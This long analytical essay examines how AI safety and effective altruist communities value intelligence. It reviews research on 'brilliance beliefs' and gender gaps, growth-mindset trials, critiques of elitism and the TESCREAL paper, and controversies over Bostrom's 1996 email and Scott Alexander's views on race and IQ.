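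One reader said the argument would be more convincing with examples of valuable safety research by people who were far from being geniuses. Another thought the request unfair, because it would be awkward to name a working researcher as "far from being a genius". The author declined to give examples, calling any such judgement subjective. The request was reasonable, since a claim about who can do good research needs evidence. But the awkwardness is also revealing, because very few scientists in any field are geniuses, and saying that a colleague isn't one should hardly count as an insult.

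*Your Goal Isn't Really to Get a Job*, from December 2025, says that talent is very unequal but not fixed, and advises readers, "Don't be a career Calvinist." The author went to "pretty generic" public colleges in Canada, expected a dull career in the civil service, and changed course after talking to 80,000 Hours. As evidence of unequal talent, the post says that the top 0.1% of papers receive about 1,000 times as many citations as the median paper. But differences between single papers are largely due to luck, and the gap between people is far smaller.

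### The case for candour

Encouragement can also do harm. For several years, leading effective altruists said the movement was short of talent rather than money. *The career and the community* (2019) calls this "a very misleading phrase" that left many talented people, particularly recent graduates without professional skills, struggling to find the work they had expected. One member argued that the movement's leaders have a duty to tell newcomers frankly that the standard is very high. On this view, people should build up their strength elsewhere and then come back, rather than hurt themselves by failing repeatedly.

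One LessWrong poster made the opposite complaint, calling the alignment community's culture broken. The poster found it deeply discouraging to hear that people above some percentile of research ability should stay in alignment and everyone else should do something different, and claimed that no other productive community did this.

One commenter disagreed, citing medicine, where a student who does badly in organic chemistry, gets low grades or fails the entrance exam will not become a doctor. The commenter added that armies, companies and universities filter people too, and that bad alignment work can do harm, so people who want to help should be realistic about their ability. Another commenter accepted that filtering was necessary but had heard "you might not be smart enough" said more openly in alignment than in any other community, including other highly selective ones. This person guessed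 that too many people gave up as a result.

Medicine is a good counterexample to the claim that no other field filters people, but its methods are very different. Medical schools publish their requirements and give everyone similar exams, so a student who fails chemistry knows what to study before trying again. Someone who hears at a party that they may not be smart enough for alignment learns only one person's opinion. Medicine also needs many competent doctors, and nobody tells a student to give up because they will never be among the best in the world.

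A frank opinion is more useful when it is more accurate. Suppose an adviser discourages the half of newcomers who seem least promising, and the adviser's impressions correlate at 0.3 with how well people would really do. The adviser would discourage about 60% of the half who would do worse, compared with 50% by tossing a coin, and about 29% of the tenth who would do best. If the adviser instead used a work sample that correlated at 0.5 with later performance, those figures would be 67% and 16%.

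Carey's career shows how such advice can go wrong. After an early internship at 80,000 Hours, he was told that he would probably be more useful as a funder than as a researcher. He then took a master's degree in bioinformatics, worked at MIRI, and became a full-time AI safety researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. The advice may have been reasonable given what he could do at the time. People who followed similar advice and gave up on research don't write posts about their careers, so nobody knows how often such advice was right.

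One commenter in the LessWrong discussion defended filtering by arguing that nobody knows how to train exceptional researchers. The commenter said an army should search for outstanding generals if each is worth 1,000 good ones, but that the search matters much less if each is worth three. By the same reasoning, wrongly turning away an outstanding person also does far more harm when the ratio is 1,000 to one. When someone asked how anyone would identify "a second Yudkowsky", the commenter suggested that Yudkowsky might acknowledge them.

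A fellowship can be honest about the odds without judging a stranger's intelligence. It can tell every applicant how few people it accepts, what successful applicants had already done, and how long a typical search for work takes. Newcomers could then limit how much time and money they risk, and try a small piece of the work before deciding. This would spare many of them years of failed applications without discouraging able people who make a poor impression.

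## Experiments and surveys on fields that prize brilliance

People in other fields have also admired a talent they believed could not be taught. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie and the psychologist Andrei Cimpian recall in *The Brilliance Paradox* that some philosophers in the 1980s spoke of "the Beam", a spotlight of brilliance that only a lucky few were born with. Leslie and Cimpian wondered whether this kind of talk affects who enters a field. Their research, and the work that followed, is mostly about women and Black Americans, because common stereotypes credit both groups with less brilliance. Unlike newcomers' accounts, which have no comparison group, these studies compare many fields, and in some studies researchers chose at random which participants would read that success takes brilliance.

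### A survey of 30 disciplines

A brilliance belief is the belief that success in a field requires a talent that cannot be taught. *The Brilliance–Belonging Model*, a 2025 review, distinguishes such beliefs from brilliance stereotypes, which are beliefs about which groups have the talent. According to the review, the two cause harm in combination. If people in a field say it needs geniuses, and most people picture a genius as a man, women may conclude that they don't belong there.

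Leslie, Cimpian, Meredith Meyer and Edward Freeland published the first large test of this idea in *Science* in 2015. They asked 1,820 American academics in 30 disciplines how far they agreed with four statements, and how far they thought others in their field would agree. One statement said that being a top scholar in their field takes "a special aptitude that just can't be taught". The researchers averaged the ratings into one score per field.

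The more a field prized brilliance, the smaller women's share of its doctorates tended to be. Women earned about half of the doctorates in molecular biology, for example, but fewer than 35% of those in philosophy, where belief in the importance of brilliance was especially strong. The correlation was −0.60, though with only 30 fields, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.3 to −0.8. The pattern also held within the sciences and within the humanities and social sciences. The correlation with Black Americans' share was −0.54. There was no clear correlation for Asian Americans, whom stereotypes do not portray as lacking brilliance.

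The researchers also tested three rival explanations:

- Women might avoid fields with very long hours.
- If ability varies more among men, the most selective fields would have the fewest women.
- Men might prefer subjects about systems, and women subjects about people.

In a model that included all three rival explanations, a field that scored one standard deviation higher on the belief that success requires brilliance had a share of women 0.56 standard deviations lower, and none of the rivals made a clear difference. But the test of selectivity was weak, because it relied on academics' estimates of how many applicants their departments admitted. A department that attracts only excellent applicants can admit many of them and still have very able students.

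### The dispute over test scores

In *Comment on “Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines”*, the economists Ginther and Kahn proposed a simpler explanation, that the fields with few women are the mathematical ones. They used scores on the GRE, an American test for applicants to graduate school. Leslie and her colleagues had looked only at a composite GRE score, which had no clear relation to women's share of doctorates. Ginther and Kahn separated the mathematical and verbal scores and matched them to 28 of the 30 fields. Women's share correlated at −0.79 with the average mathematical score, compared with −0.58 for brilliance beliefs. When they added the mathematical score, the verbal score and the ratio between the two to the model, brilliance beliefs no longer predicted women's share. Scott Alexander had made a similar argument on Slate Star Codex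 a few months earlier.

Cimpian and Leslie, in *Response to Comment on “Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions”*, answered that the economists' three test variables were nearly the same information entered three times. Statisticians measure this kind of overlap with the variance inflation factor:

VIF = 1 / (1 − *R*²)

Here *R*² is the share of one predictor's variation that the other predictors explain. A common upper limit for the VIF is 10, which means that the others explain 90%. In Ginther and Kahn's preferred models, the VIF of the mathematical score and of the ratio ran from 3,258 to 5,046, so the other predictors explained more than 99.9% of each. Estimates from such a model are very unstable. One implied that raising the ratio by one SD would lower women's share by 17 SD, which is impossible.

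The table shows how the estimate for brilliance beliefs varies by model. Each figure is the difference in women's share, in standard deviations, for a field one standard deviation higher in brilliance belief.

| Test scores in the model | Whose model | Estimate for brilliance beliefs | *P*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical, verbal and their ratio | Ginther and Kahn | −0.03 | 0.89 |
| Mathematical and verbal | Ginther and Kahn | −0.32 | 0.13 |
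| Mathematical and verbal | Cimpian and Leslie | −0.40 | 0.036 |
| Mathematical only | Cimpian and Leslie | −0.37 | 0.015 |

Cimpian and Leslie were right to reject the model in the top row. In the next two rows, the two sides used the same scores and got similar estimates, but they disagreed on statistical significance, mainly because they weighted the fields differently. Cimpian and Leslie reported that brilliance beliefs predicted women's share in all 22 models without extreme overlap, but all 22 used the same 28 fields, so they are much weaker support than 22 separate studies would be. In the bottom row's model, the mathematical score was also the stronger predictor, at −0.63.

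Mathematical ability alone does not easily explain the shortage of women in philosophy. Applicants in philosophy and molecular biology had the same average mathematical score (153), and the philosophy applicants' verbal scores were even higher, yet philosophy had far fewer women. One field cannot settle the question, but philosophy is the field closest to conceptual alignment work.

Cimpian and Leslie added that test scores may reflect beliefs about brilliance, since a girl who thinks mathematics requires a gift may study less of it. Ginther and Kahn partly agreed: they thought girls should learn that mathematics is "99% perspiration", but that the beliefs of parents and schoolteachers mattered more than those of professors.

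Researchers have found the same correlation using other measures of belief. *Women are underrepresented in fields where success is believed to require brilliance* (Meyer, Cimpian and Leslie, 2015) found it in the general public's opinions. *Factors Influencing High School Students' Interest in pSTEM* found almost exactly the same figure (−0.598) using high school students' ratings of 21 fields. *The Frequency of "Brilliant" and "Genius" in Teaching Evaluations* counted the two words in over 14 million student reviews of instructors. Fields where students used them more often had fewer women and fewer Black Americans, even after the researchers adjusted for mathematics scores. So people broadly agree about which fields prize brilliance. But these studies can't establish what causes the pattern, because they all compare beliefs with women's share of degrees in largely the same fields.

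### Job adverts that ask for brilliance

Experiments are better evidence about causes. Lin Bian, Leslie, Mary Murphy and Cimpian (2018) showed people descriptions of internships, jobs and university courses that stressed either brilliance or dedication. Stressing brilliance made women less interested but had little effect on men.

A separate team tested the effect again with adapted versions of the same adverts. In Lourenco, Novick and colleagues (2026), in *Gender representation begets gender representation*, the brilliance advert asked for a "high IQ, superior reasoning skills, and a knack for big, bold ideas", while the other asked for a "strong work ethic". The largest of their experiments had 991 participants and a plan registered in advance. The test statistics imply roughly these differences in how interested people were in applying:

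| Comparison | Difference in interest |
|---|---|
| Women shown the dedication advert, compared with women shown the brilliance advert | +0.50 SD |
| Men shown the dedication advert, compared with men shown the brilliance advert | +0.16 SD (not statistically significant) |
| Women compared with men, brilliance advert | −0.38 SD |
| Women compared with men, dedication advert | −0.04 SD |

A difference of half an SD means that a random woman who read the dedication advert has about a 64% chance of being more interested than one who read the other advert. An earlier experiment by the same team, with 194 people, found a similar effect among women. In another, with 399 people, both sexes slightly preferred the dedication advert, and the difference between them was not significant. The effect on women's interest therefore seems real and moderate, though it varies between experiments.

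Lourenco and colleagues also told people how many of the company's employees were women, which often mattered more than the advert's wording. Women were at least 0.65 SD more interested when 75% or 90% of the employees were women than when the same share were men. When the majority was only 60%, its gender made no difference. In the experiment with 399 people, women expected to belong more at a mostly female company that wanted brilliance than at a mostly male one that wanted dedication. When three-quarters of the employees were men, the wording had no clear effect on women's sense of belonging, but the groups of about 50 were too small to rule out a modest effect. Since most members of the rationalist community are men, an AI safety organisation that only rewrote its adverts might gain less than it hoped.

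All these jobs were imaginary, and the participants were paid online survey takers. Saying they would apply did not commit them to anything, and real applicants also think about pay, location and whether they care about the work.

In experiments with 1,150 adults, Bian, Leslie and Cimpian (2018) found that people asked to refer someone they knew for a job were less likely to name a woman when the description stressed intellectual ability. This could be a serious problem in a small field where employers often hire through people they know.

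### When children link brilliance with men

Bian, Leslie and Cimpian (2017) ran four studies with 400 American children aged five to seven to find out when the stereotype appears. In one task, children heard a story about somebody "really, really smart" and guessed which of four unfamiliar adults it was about. At five, boys and girls both tended to choose someone of their own sex. At six and seven, girls were less likely than boys to do so, though they still expected girls to get good marks at school.

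The researchers then said that one game was for "really, really smart" children and another was for children who try very hard. Girls of six and seven were less interested than boys in the first game and about equally interested in the second. Only 64 children took part in this study, so the estimate is imprecise. Jill Jaxon and colleagues (2019) found the stereotype again among children of five and six when the pictures showed White adults, but not when they showed Black adults.

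Older girls also worry more than boys about talent. *Gender differences in attitudes toward academic effort and boys’ underachievement* uses data from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds. Girls agreed 0.38 standard deviations more strongly than boys that failing makes them afraid they might not have enough talent. A random girl would agree more strongly than a random boy about 61% of the time, so the two groups overlap a lot.

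Children may learn some of this from books. According to *Children’s books about scientists convey demotivating messages*, biographies for children describe scientific ability as inborn about as often as they describe it as developed. The odds of a message about inborn ability were about twice as high for physicists, engineers and computer scientists as for other scientists. These counts do not measure the books' effect on readers.

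### Impostor feelings and competition

Many successful people privately fear that they are less able than others think, which psychologists call impostor feelings. Melis Muradoglu and colleagues (2022) surveyed 4,870 academics in more than 80 fields at nine American research universities. Women, especially those from under-represented racial groups, and early-career academics reported stronger impostor feelings in fields that placed more emphasis on brilliance. Academics with stronger impostor feelings also felt that they belonged less and were less confident of succeeding.

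The finding about career stage is probably the most relevant to AI safety, and it fits the newcomers' accounts. But the survey took place at one point in time, so it cannot show that a field's beliefs caused the impostor feelings. Anxious people may perceive more emphasis on brilliance around them. People who doubt themselves may also leave before they become senior, which would make impostor feelings seem to fade with experience even if nobody got over them.

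Students may put less weight on brilliance than academics do. In *Beliefs in “Brilliance” and Belonging Uncertainty in Male and Female STEM Students*, students in nearly every field tended to reject the statements about brilliance, while the American academics had on average agreed with them. The difference may be partly due to how the questions defined success. Belief in brilliance was still strongest in physics and mathematics, and students who held it more strongly were less sure that they belonged.

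Fierce competition may partly explain why women are less interested than men in fields that prize brilliance. Andrea Vial and colleagues (2022) studied "masculinity contest culture", in which people at work compete ruthlessly and avoid showing weakness. Their three preregistered studies included 870 members of the public and 1,347 academics. Participants expected more of this culture in fields and organisations that valued brilliance, and women made this association more strongly than men. People who perceived such a culture were less interested in the field or organisation, expected to belong less and had stronger impostor feelings. When the researchers described a brilliance-oriented organisation as less cut-throat, the gap between men's and women's interest disappeared.

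If that result is right, an organisation could keep demanding exceptional ability and still attract more women by showing that its staff help each other. The 2026 experiments on adverts partly support this explanation. After Lourenco and colleagues adjusted for expected competition and for how similar people felt to the staff, the wording of the advert no longer had a clear effect on belonging. However, they measured both factors but did not vary them at random, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

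### Cultures of genius

Mary Murphy and Carol Dweck, the psychologist who popularised the idea of a "growth mindset", use the phrase "culture of genius" for organisations whose members treat intelligence as fixed and admire those who have it. In experiments they published in 2010, students applied to join a club. Applicants who had read that the club saw intelligence as fixed emphasised their own intelligence, while those who had read that it saw intelligence as something people develop emphasised their motivation. The club's apparent view also affected how participants later saw themselves and whom they chose to hire. These were short laboratory studies with students, but they support Geoffrey Miller's warning about competitive displays of intelligence.

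Elizabeth Canning, Murphy and colleagues (2020) looked for the same thing in companies. They coded the mission statements of Fortune 500 companies for signs that management saw talent as fixed, and compared them with employees' reviews on Glassdoor. Employees rated the culture lower at companies whose statements suggested this view. The researchers also surveyed more than 500 employees at seven large companies. Those who thought their employer treated talent as fixed reported less collaboration, innovation, integrity and trust. Both results are correlational, and an unhappy employee may think worse of an employer in every respect. The researchers ran an experiment too, but its participants only read about a company and predicted what working there would be like.

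An earlier study by Canning and colleagues (2019) examined the actual grades of more than 15,000 students taught by 150 science professors. Black, Latino and Native American students got lower grades on average than White and Asian students, and the gap was about twice as large in courses whose professors believed that ability is fixed (roughly 0.2 grade points, compared with 0.1). Students also said that these professors motivated them less. The sample is large and the outcome matters, but the students chose their own courses, and professors who see ability as fixed may also differ in how they teach or mark.

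### Large trials of growth-mindset teaching

Researchers have tested whether students benefit from being taught that they can develop their abilities, as they should if belief in fixed talent does so much damage. Across tens of thousands of students, the average benefit is small.

David Yeager and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known trial, with about 12,000 American pupils aged 14 or 15 in 65 schools. They randomly assigned some pupils to take two short online lessons, which taught that the brain grows stronger with effort. Among pupils with lower marks, the lessons raised average grades by 0.10 points on a four-point scale, or 0.11 SD, enough to move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. That is a good result for less than an hour of lessons, but much less than enthusiasts had promised. A trial in England with about 5,000 pupils aged 10 and 11 found no benefit.

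Brooke Macnamara and Alexander Burgoyne (2023) combined 63 studies of growth mindset interventions, with almost 98,000 participants, and found an average effect on achievement of 0.05 SD. The effect was no longer significant after they corrected for studies with poor results going unpublished, and in the six best studies it was only 0.02 SD. In another review that year, Jeni Burnette and colleagues put more weight on differences between groups and found larger benefits for the students who most needed help. Both reviews found small average effects, and they differ mainly on whether the effect is reliably larger for some students.

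These trials tried to change what students believe, while the research on brilliance is mostly about what professors, employers and colleagues believe. Telling one person that ability can grow may do little good if everyone around them thinks otherwise. In a later analysis of the American trial, Yeager and colleagues (2022) found that the lessons improved mathematics grades only in classes whose teachers also had a growth mindset. The trial did not assign pupils to teachers at random, so other differences between the classes may explain this. The trials are a reason to doubt that a reassuring talk at the start of an AI safety fellowship would have much effect.

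### What would settle the question for AI safety

None of these researchers studied AI safety, where the effects could be stronger or weaker. Theoretical alignment work resembles mathematics and philosophy, where the belief that success takes brilliance is strong. Newcomers may also meet the same few hundred people at work, at conferences and at parties, which makes the field's opinion of them harder to escape than in a large profession. However, people who come to LessWrong may enjoy talk about intelligence, and may care enough about the risk from AI to tolerate an atmosphere that would drive them out of an ordinary job. The adverts also had little effect on men, who make up most of the community.

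The research also doesn't show that people are wrong to think success in some fields requires brilliance. Higher ability does predict more scientific achievement, and an organisation that needs rare talent might reasonably say so openly, even if that puts off some applicants. Whether it should depends on whether those applicants include some of the best, which none of the experiments on adverts measured.

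A survey would be the easiest place to start. Researchers could give the four statements and a standard impostor questionnaire to people in AI safety, and to machine learning researchers and mathematicians at the same career stage. They should report respondents' own beliefs separately from what respondents think others believe, because the AE Studio survey found a gap between the two. They should ask both what it takes to make a useful contribution and what it takes to be a top researcher, and survey the same people again two years later, including those who have left the field.

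A randomised trial of real adverts would reveal more about causes. Several fellowships could jointly advertise to students at many universities, randomly assigning each university either an advert that stressed exceptional intellect or one that stressed persistence and careful work. Randomising by university would make friends less likely to compare the two versions. All applicants would then do the same work test, and the markers would not know their names or which advert they had seen.

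Such a trial would need to be large. If 25% of applicants were women with one version and 30% with the other, the organisers would need about 1,250 applicants per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To find out whether one version attracts a fifth fewer strong applicants, they would need about 350 strong applicants from one version and 280 from the other. If one applicant in ten is strong, the version that attracts more of them would need about 3,500 applicants in total. The numbers would have to be higher still because students at the same university tend to resemble one another. AI safety fellowships receive enough applications that several of them could probably run this trial together within a year or two.

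## Critics who link the talk of intelligence to elitism and eugenics

Some critics think that admiring intelligence does worse harm than discouraging good applicants. They say that it concentrates power in a narrow group, that the idea of intelligence is still tied to the history of eugenics, and that parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities tolerate or promote claims that some races are less intelligent than others. Some of these charges are much better supported than others.

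Critics and defenders both tend to run together three beliefs:

- IQ tests measure something real, and genes explain part of the variation in scores.
- More intelligent people are worth more than other people.
- Genes explain differences in average IQ between racial groups.

Strong evidence shows that IQ is measurable and partly heritable, and twin studies attribute about half of the variation, or more among adults, to genes. No test result could establish that clever people are worth more, because that is a moral view. The disputed form of hereditarianism claims that genes help explain differences in average IQ between races, which does not follow from the heritability of IQ. The biologist Richard Lewontin illustrated this with a bag of mixed seed scattered over two plots, one with rich soil and one with poor soil. Differences in height within each plot are genetic, because every plant there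 has the same soil, but the difference between the two plots' averages comes entirely from the soil. Black and White Americans differ in average test scores, but they also differ in wealth, schooling and health, and nobody has shown that genes explain any of the gap in scores.

### Power in a narrow group

In 2020 Cremer, who later described the PELTIV draft, argued that effective altruists agreed with one another too much. Members praised people and organisations as "value-aligned", though she could find no published definition of the term. A group that agrees spends less time arguing, so people who want to get the most good out of limited money prefer to hire and fund others like themselves. Cremer thought this would gradually destroy the movement's ability to notice its own mistakes, and that admiration for intelligence made it worse:

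1. Members admire a few leaders for their intelligence and defer to them.
2. The leaders decide who gets grants and jobs, and tend to choose people who think as they do.
3. A member who finds a leader's decision puzzling may have spotted an error or may have failed to understand it. Many stay silent because they don't want to seem slow.
4. People who don't fit in leave or never join, so those who remain agree even more.
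5. Members trust one another's intelligence above that of outside experts, and dismiss critics without looking closely.

Cremer's account doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. She based it mostly on her own experience between 2015 and 2020, and said she didn't know how often what she described happened. She listed a dozen people whom members revered, all of them men, including Yudkowsky, Christiano and Alexander. She knew of no record of their IQs. One reader shared her worry about hero worship but thought some of her examples, such as admiring questions to the philosopher William MacAskill, were ordinary politeness.

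Her best data were about ethics. In 2019, 81% of effective altruists in the movement's survey favoured consequentialism, the view that only the results of an action make it right or wrong, compared with 23% of professional philosophers in another survey. A movement devoted to doing the most good will naturally attract consequentialists, so this is weak evidence that anyone suppressed other views. But people with the same outlook may also make the same mistakes, however they came together. Suppose *n* advisers each make a typical error of size *s*, and their errors correlate at *ρ*. The typical error of their average is:

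error = *s* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

If ten advisers each have a typical error of 1 and their errors are independent, their average has a typical error of 0.32. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 0.74. Five outsiders with independent errors that are typically 50% larger would do slightly better, at 0.67. Nobody has measured how strongly effective altruists' errors correlate, but a funder who consults only very able people with similar views may be getting less from them than it seems.

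*Doing EA Better*, an anonymous essay from January 2023, extended the argument. About ten effective altruists wrote it shortly after the collapse of FTX and said they had reached most of their criticisms independently. They argued that training individuals to reason well does not make a group wise, because a group's wisdom depends more on who belongs to it, who controls the money and what people feel free to say. In the section later republished as *We are incredibly homogenous*, they described the average member, whom they called Sam, as a White man from an elite university who believes he is much more intelligent than most people. They wanted the movement to consult more outside experts and give its members a say in large funding decisions.

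The writers thought the FTX scandal had greatly strengthened their case. It does support them, since many members had trusted Bankman-Fried partly because he seemed brilliant. But professional investors with no ties to the movement trusted him too, and lost hundreds of millions of dollars. The writers also said that people who criticized the movement openly could lose their careers and grants. Defenders can point to a contest in 2022 that offered about $100,000 for criticism of effective altruism. Cremer had anticipated this kind of reply. She said that members welcomed minor disagreements and took them as proof of the movement's openness. When she and the researcher Luke Kemp published a critique of the study of existential risk, they felt that readers demanded far more evidence from them than from writers with more orthodox views. Authors are poor judges of how fairly others treat their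 work, but the complaint is specific enough to test.

Defenders of elitism mostly argue from results. In *What's the justification for EA being so elitist?*, someone asked why organisations should look for the top 0.1% of candidates instead of the top 1%. The philosopher Richard Chappell replied that it presumably depends on how much more the very best achieve than the good. His argument supports selective hiring but doesn't establish which signs of ability to use. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had screened perhaps 10,000 applicants for more than 50 jobs. One of its recruiters wrote in the comments on *On elitism in EA* that screening for elite backgrounds was "a lazy heuristic" and that employers could often do much better. Another commenter was more concerned about consent, and wanted people who work on existential risk to act through governments and win wide public support.

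Power over AI safety funding is concentrated in Open Philanthropy, mainly because one very rich couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, provided most of the movement's money. It would be concentrated there even if nobody cared about IQ, though admiration for intelligence probably makes people more willing to accept the arrangement. Letting members vote on grants would spread the power among more people, but they would still belong to the narrow group the critics describe.

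### How people have used the idea of intelligence

Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, argues that people have often used the idea of intelligence itself to justify ruling over others. Aristotle argued that people who lack reason are slaves by nature. For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans based authority on birth or divine right and cared more about piety than cleverness. The argument from intellect returned in the seventeenth century, when republicans wanted rulers chosen for their talents and colonial powers wanted a reason to take other people's land.

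In the nineteenth century, scientists tried to support such rankings with measurements, at first by comparing skull sizes. Francis Galton argued in 1869 that mental ability was hereditary, and in 1883 he coined the word "eugenics" for improving the human stock. He wanted "the more suitable races or strains of blood" to prevail over others. The French psychologist Alfred Binet devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905 to find children who needed extra teaching, but American psychologists who believed in eugenics then turned it into a way of ranking everybody.

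Two of those psychologists shaped the methods that rationalists later used. Lewis Terman, who followed the gifted Californian children, also predicted that testing would reveal "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence". Before he created the SAT, Carl Brigham wrote a book that used army test scores to rank European "races" against one another and above Black Americans. The book helped bring about stricter immigration laws. He later admitted that his racial analysis was baseless.

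Cave says that Brigham designed the SAT to keep America's leading universities mostly White. Whatever Brigham intended, Harvard began using the test in the 1930s to find scholarship students outside the usual private schools, and Julian Stanley used it to find children whom schools were failing to challenge. The test's origins are therefore a poor guide to why a particular recruiter uses it. Cave himself takes no position on the science of general intelligence and writes that its misuse does not discredit the whole field.

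He complains that people in AI treat intelligence as the source of everything good. He quotes a 2014 article by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists, who wrote that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence". He points out that people in other periods gave as much credit to hard work, thrift and moral character. This is a fair criticism of the rationalists too, and it fits the evidence that research success depends on many traits.

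He is less convincing about the fear of superintelligent AI. He suggests that people who have long justified their own power by their intelligence naturally expect a more intelligent machine to enslave them. This may partly explain why some people find the idea gripping, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. A system that can find security flaws faster than people can fix them is dangerous whatever its critics or makers believe about intelligence and power. Quinn (2026), in *Disabling Intelligences*, an essay about a book that links AI to eugenics, goes further and calls it "hyperbolic" to ask whether AI will surpass human intelligence. But AI systems were proving major theorems by 2026, so the question was reasonable.

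### The TESCREAL paper

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the most ambitious version of the historical charge in 2024, in the journal *First Monday*. Their paper is about seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The initials spell TESCREAL. They coined the acronym while Torres was editing a series of articles on modern eugenics, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* As Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, and Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* set it out, the argument has five steps:

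1. Galton and his followers wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. American states sterilised people by force, and California continued until 1979.
2. In 1957 the biologist Julian Huxley, soon to be president of the British Eugenics Society, promoted "transhumanism", the idea that humanity should use science to transcend itself.
3. Organised transhumanist groups formed from 1988, and the other movements then grew up among many of the same people.
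4. The movements still share discriminatory attitudes with the early eugenicists, including a preoccupation with IQ.
5. Their wealthy supporters fund the race to build AGI, which therefore continues the eugenic project.

Gebru and Torres conclude that developers should build systems with a definite purpose. Engineers can test such a system against its intended job, but nobody can write a complete test for a machine that is supposed to do everything. This is a serious argument about safety, and it does not depend on the history of Galton and eugenics.

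The link between Huxley and eugenics is real, although he also co-wrote a 1935 book attacking Nazi ideas about race. The movements do overlap. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum who disliked much of the criticism of the paper observed that nearly all the labels fit both Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Even Brennan, whose review *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* is hostile, says the concept helps outsiders see assumptions that people in Silicon Valley rarely state, such as that human minds are not unique. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but they share many views that most people would find strange.

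Brennan objects that Torres writes as if anyone who holds one of these beliefs holds them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in living forever or settling space. *Against TESCREALISM* argues that the acronym lumps people together to discredit them. It also argues that effective altruism did not come out of eugenics, since MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord started it to help the global poor. In *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition*, a longtermist calls it "farcical" to equate transhumanism with eugenics but accepts that the movement has a gender and racial imbalance.

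Some of the paper's connections are very weak. Globaia, which cites the paper, lists a $5.16 million Open Philanthropy grant under Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a charity whose director advises xAI. The final step of the argument also leaves out simpler motives. Companies and governments with no interest in transhumanism want AGI because it would be profitable and powerful.

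Critics of Gebru and Torres mainly argue that an idea can have bad origins and still be sound. Galton also developed the statistics of correlation, which scientists who despise his politics use every day. Gebru and Torres could answer that they are describing present attitudes as well as origins. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society quotes, they say that racism, ableism and other prejudices "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI". But a collection of quotations from prominent people cannot establish how common these attitudes are. They also count interest in IQ as evidence of prejudice because early eugenicists shared it, but a person can believe that IQ predicts exam results without thinking that anyone deserves less respect.

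### Bostrom's email

Bostrom ran Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the alignment problem to a wide audience. In 1996, as a student, he wrote to a transhumanist mailing list about the value of speaking bluntly. His example was "Blacks are more stupid than whites", and he added, "I like that sentence and think it is true," according to Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email*. He said he did not dislike Black people or think it fair to treat them badly. The College Fix quotes his explanation that he thought their average IQ was probably lower. He then used a racial slur to illustrate how he expected most people to hear the sentence.

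Bostrom (2023) published an apology on 9 January 2023, after hearing that someone was searching the list's archives. He called the email disgusting, said it did not represent his views then or now, and noted that he had apologised on the list within a day of sending it. He wrote that unequal access to education, food and health care was deeply unfair and could cause differences in ability. He said he was not an expert on whether genes also contribute to differences between groups and would leave that question to others.

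That last passage caused much of the anger. *Nick Bostrom's apology for an old email* shared the letter and said it sounded like a "dog-whistle", a coded signal to people who hold racist views. In *Does EA understand how to apologize for things?*, titotal wrote that people on all sides condemned the original email, but some saw nothing wrong with the apology because it contained no factual errors. titotal replied that people judge an apology by whether it is a good apology. *I support Bostrom* argued that nobody should judge him by an email he sent decades earlier as a student. A reader who broadly agreed still thought less of Bostrom as a "grand strategist for humanity" if this was the best apology he could write.

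Bostrom's answer about genes can be read as honest caution or as a refusal to take back what he had said. He had repudiated the email as a whole, but readers wanted to know whether he still believed its claim about Black people, and he did not answer directly. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words within days. Oxford University investigated and told him in August 2023, "we do not consider you to be a racist". It also accepted that his apology was sincere.

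Critics have drawn wider conclusions about his work. Vice reports that he once listed "dysgenic pressures", meaning that less intelligent people might have more children, among the threats to humanity's future. He did so in a 2002 paper, but added that IQ scores had been rising and that other developments would overtake such a slow process. When the Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, the Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity* welcomed the closure and linked it to this way of thinking. The institute said that the university faculty it belonged to had frozen its hiring and fundraising since 2020, more than two years before the email became public.

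The same article criticises Bostrom's colleague Anders Sandberg, who had defended him by saying that standards of offensiveness change. The defence was weak because the slur was deeply offensive in 1996 too. But the article also quotes the sociologist Linsey McGoey, who objects to "spurious connections between IQ and intelligence". McGoey does not need to reject IQ testing in order to reject racism, and doing so gives defenders an easy reply.

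Debates like this also do harm that no investigation measures. Habiba Banu, in *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's apology for an old email*, wrote that she found arguments about race and IQ "exceptionally emotionally tough" and would not take part in long exchanges in the comments. In a community that gives status for intelligence, saying that one race is less intelligent also implies that fewer of its members belong near the top. Members of that race then have to choose between defending themselves and staying out of the discussion.

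### Alexander, Manifest and Thorstad's series

Scott Alexander has been more willing than Bostrom to discuss the subject. Some writers use the phrase "human biodiversity" for the claim that races differ genetically in socially important traits, including intelligence. In a private 2014 email, Alexander told an acquaintance that the claim was probably partly correct, or at least that nobody could prove it wrong. The acquaintance published the email in 2021, against Alexander's wishes.

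That month *The New York Times* reported that Alexander had aligned himself with Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book that discussed race and IQ. Alexander said the newspaper had misled its readers, and he correctly pointed out that in the post in question he had agreed with Murray about poverty and had not mentioned race. In January 2025 he defended the psychologist Richard Lynn's very low estimates of average IQ in several African countries. Many researchers consider Lynn's data worthless because he often relied on small and unrepresentative samples. Alexander thought the estimates plausible but argued that poor health, nutrition and schooling could explain much of the gap, whereas hereditarians usually emphasize genetics.

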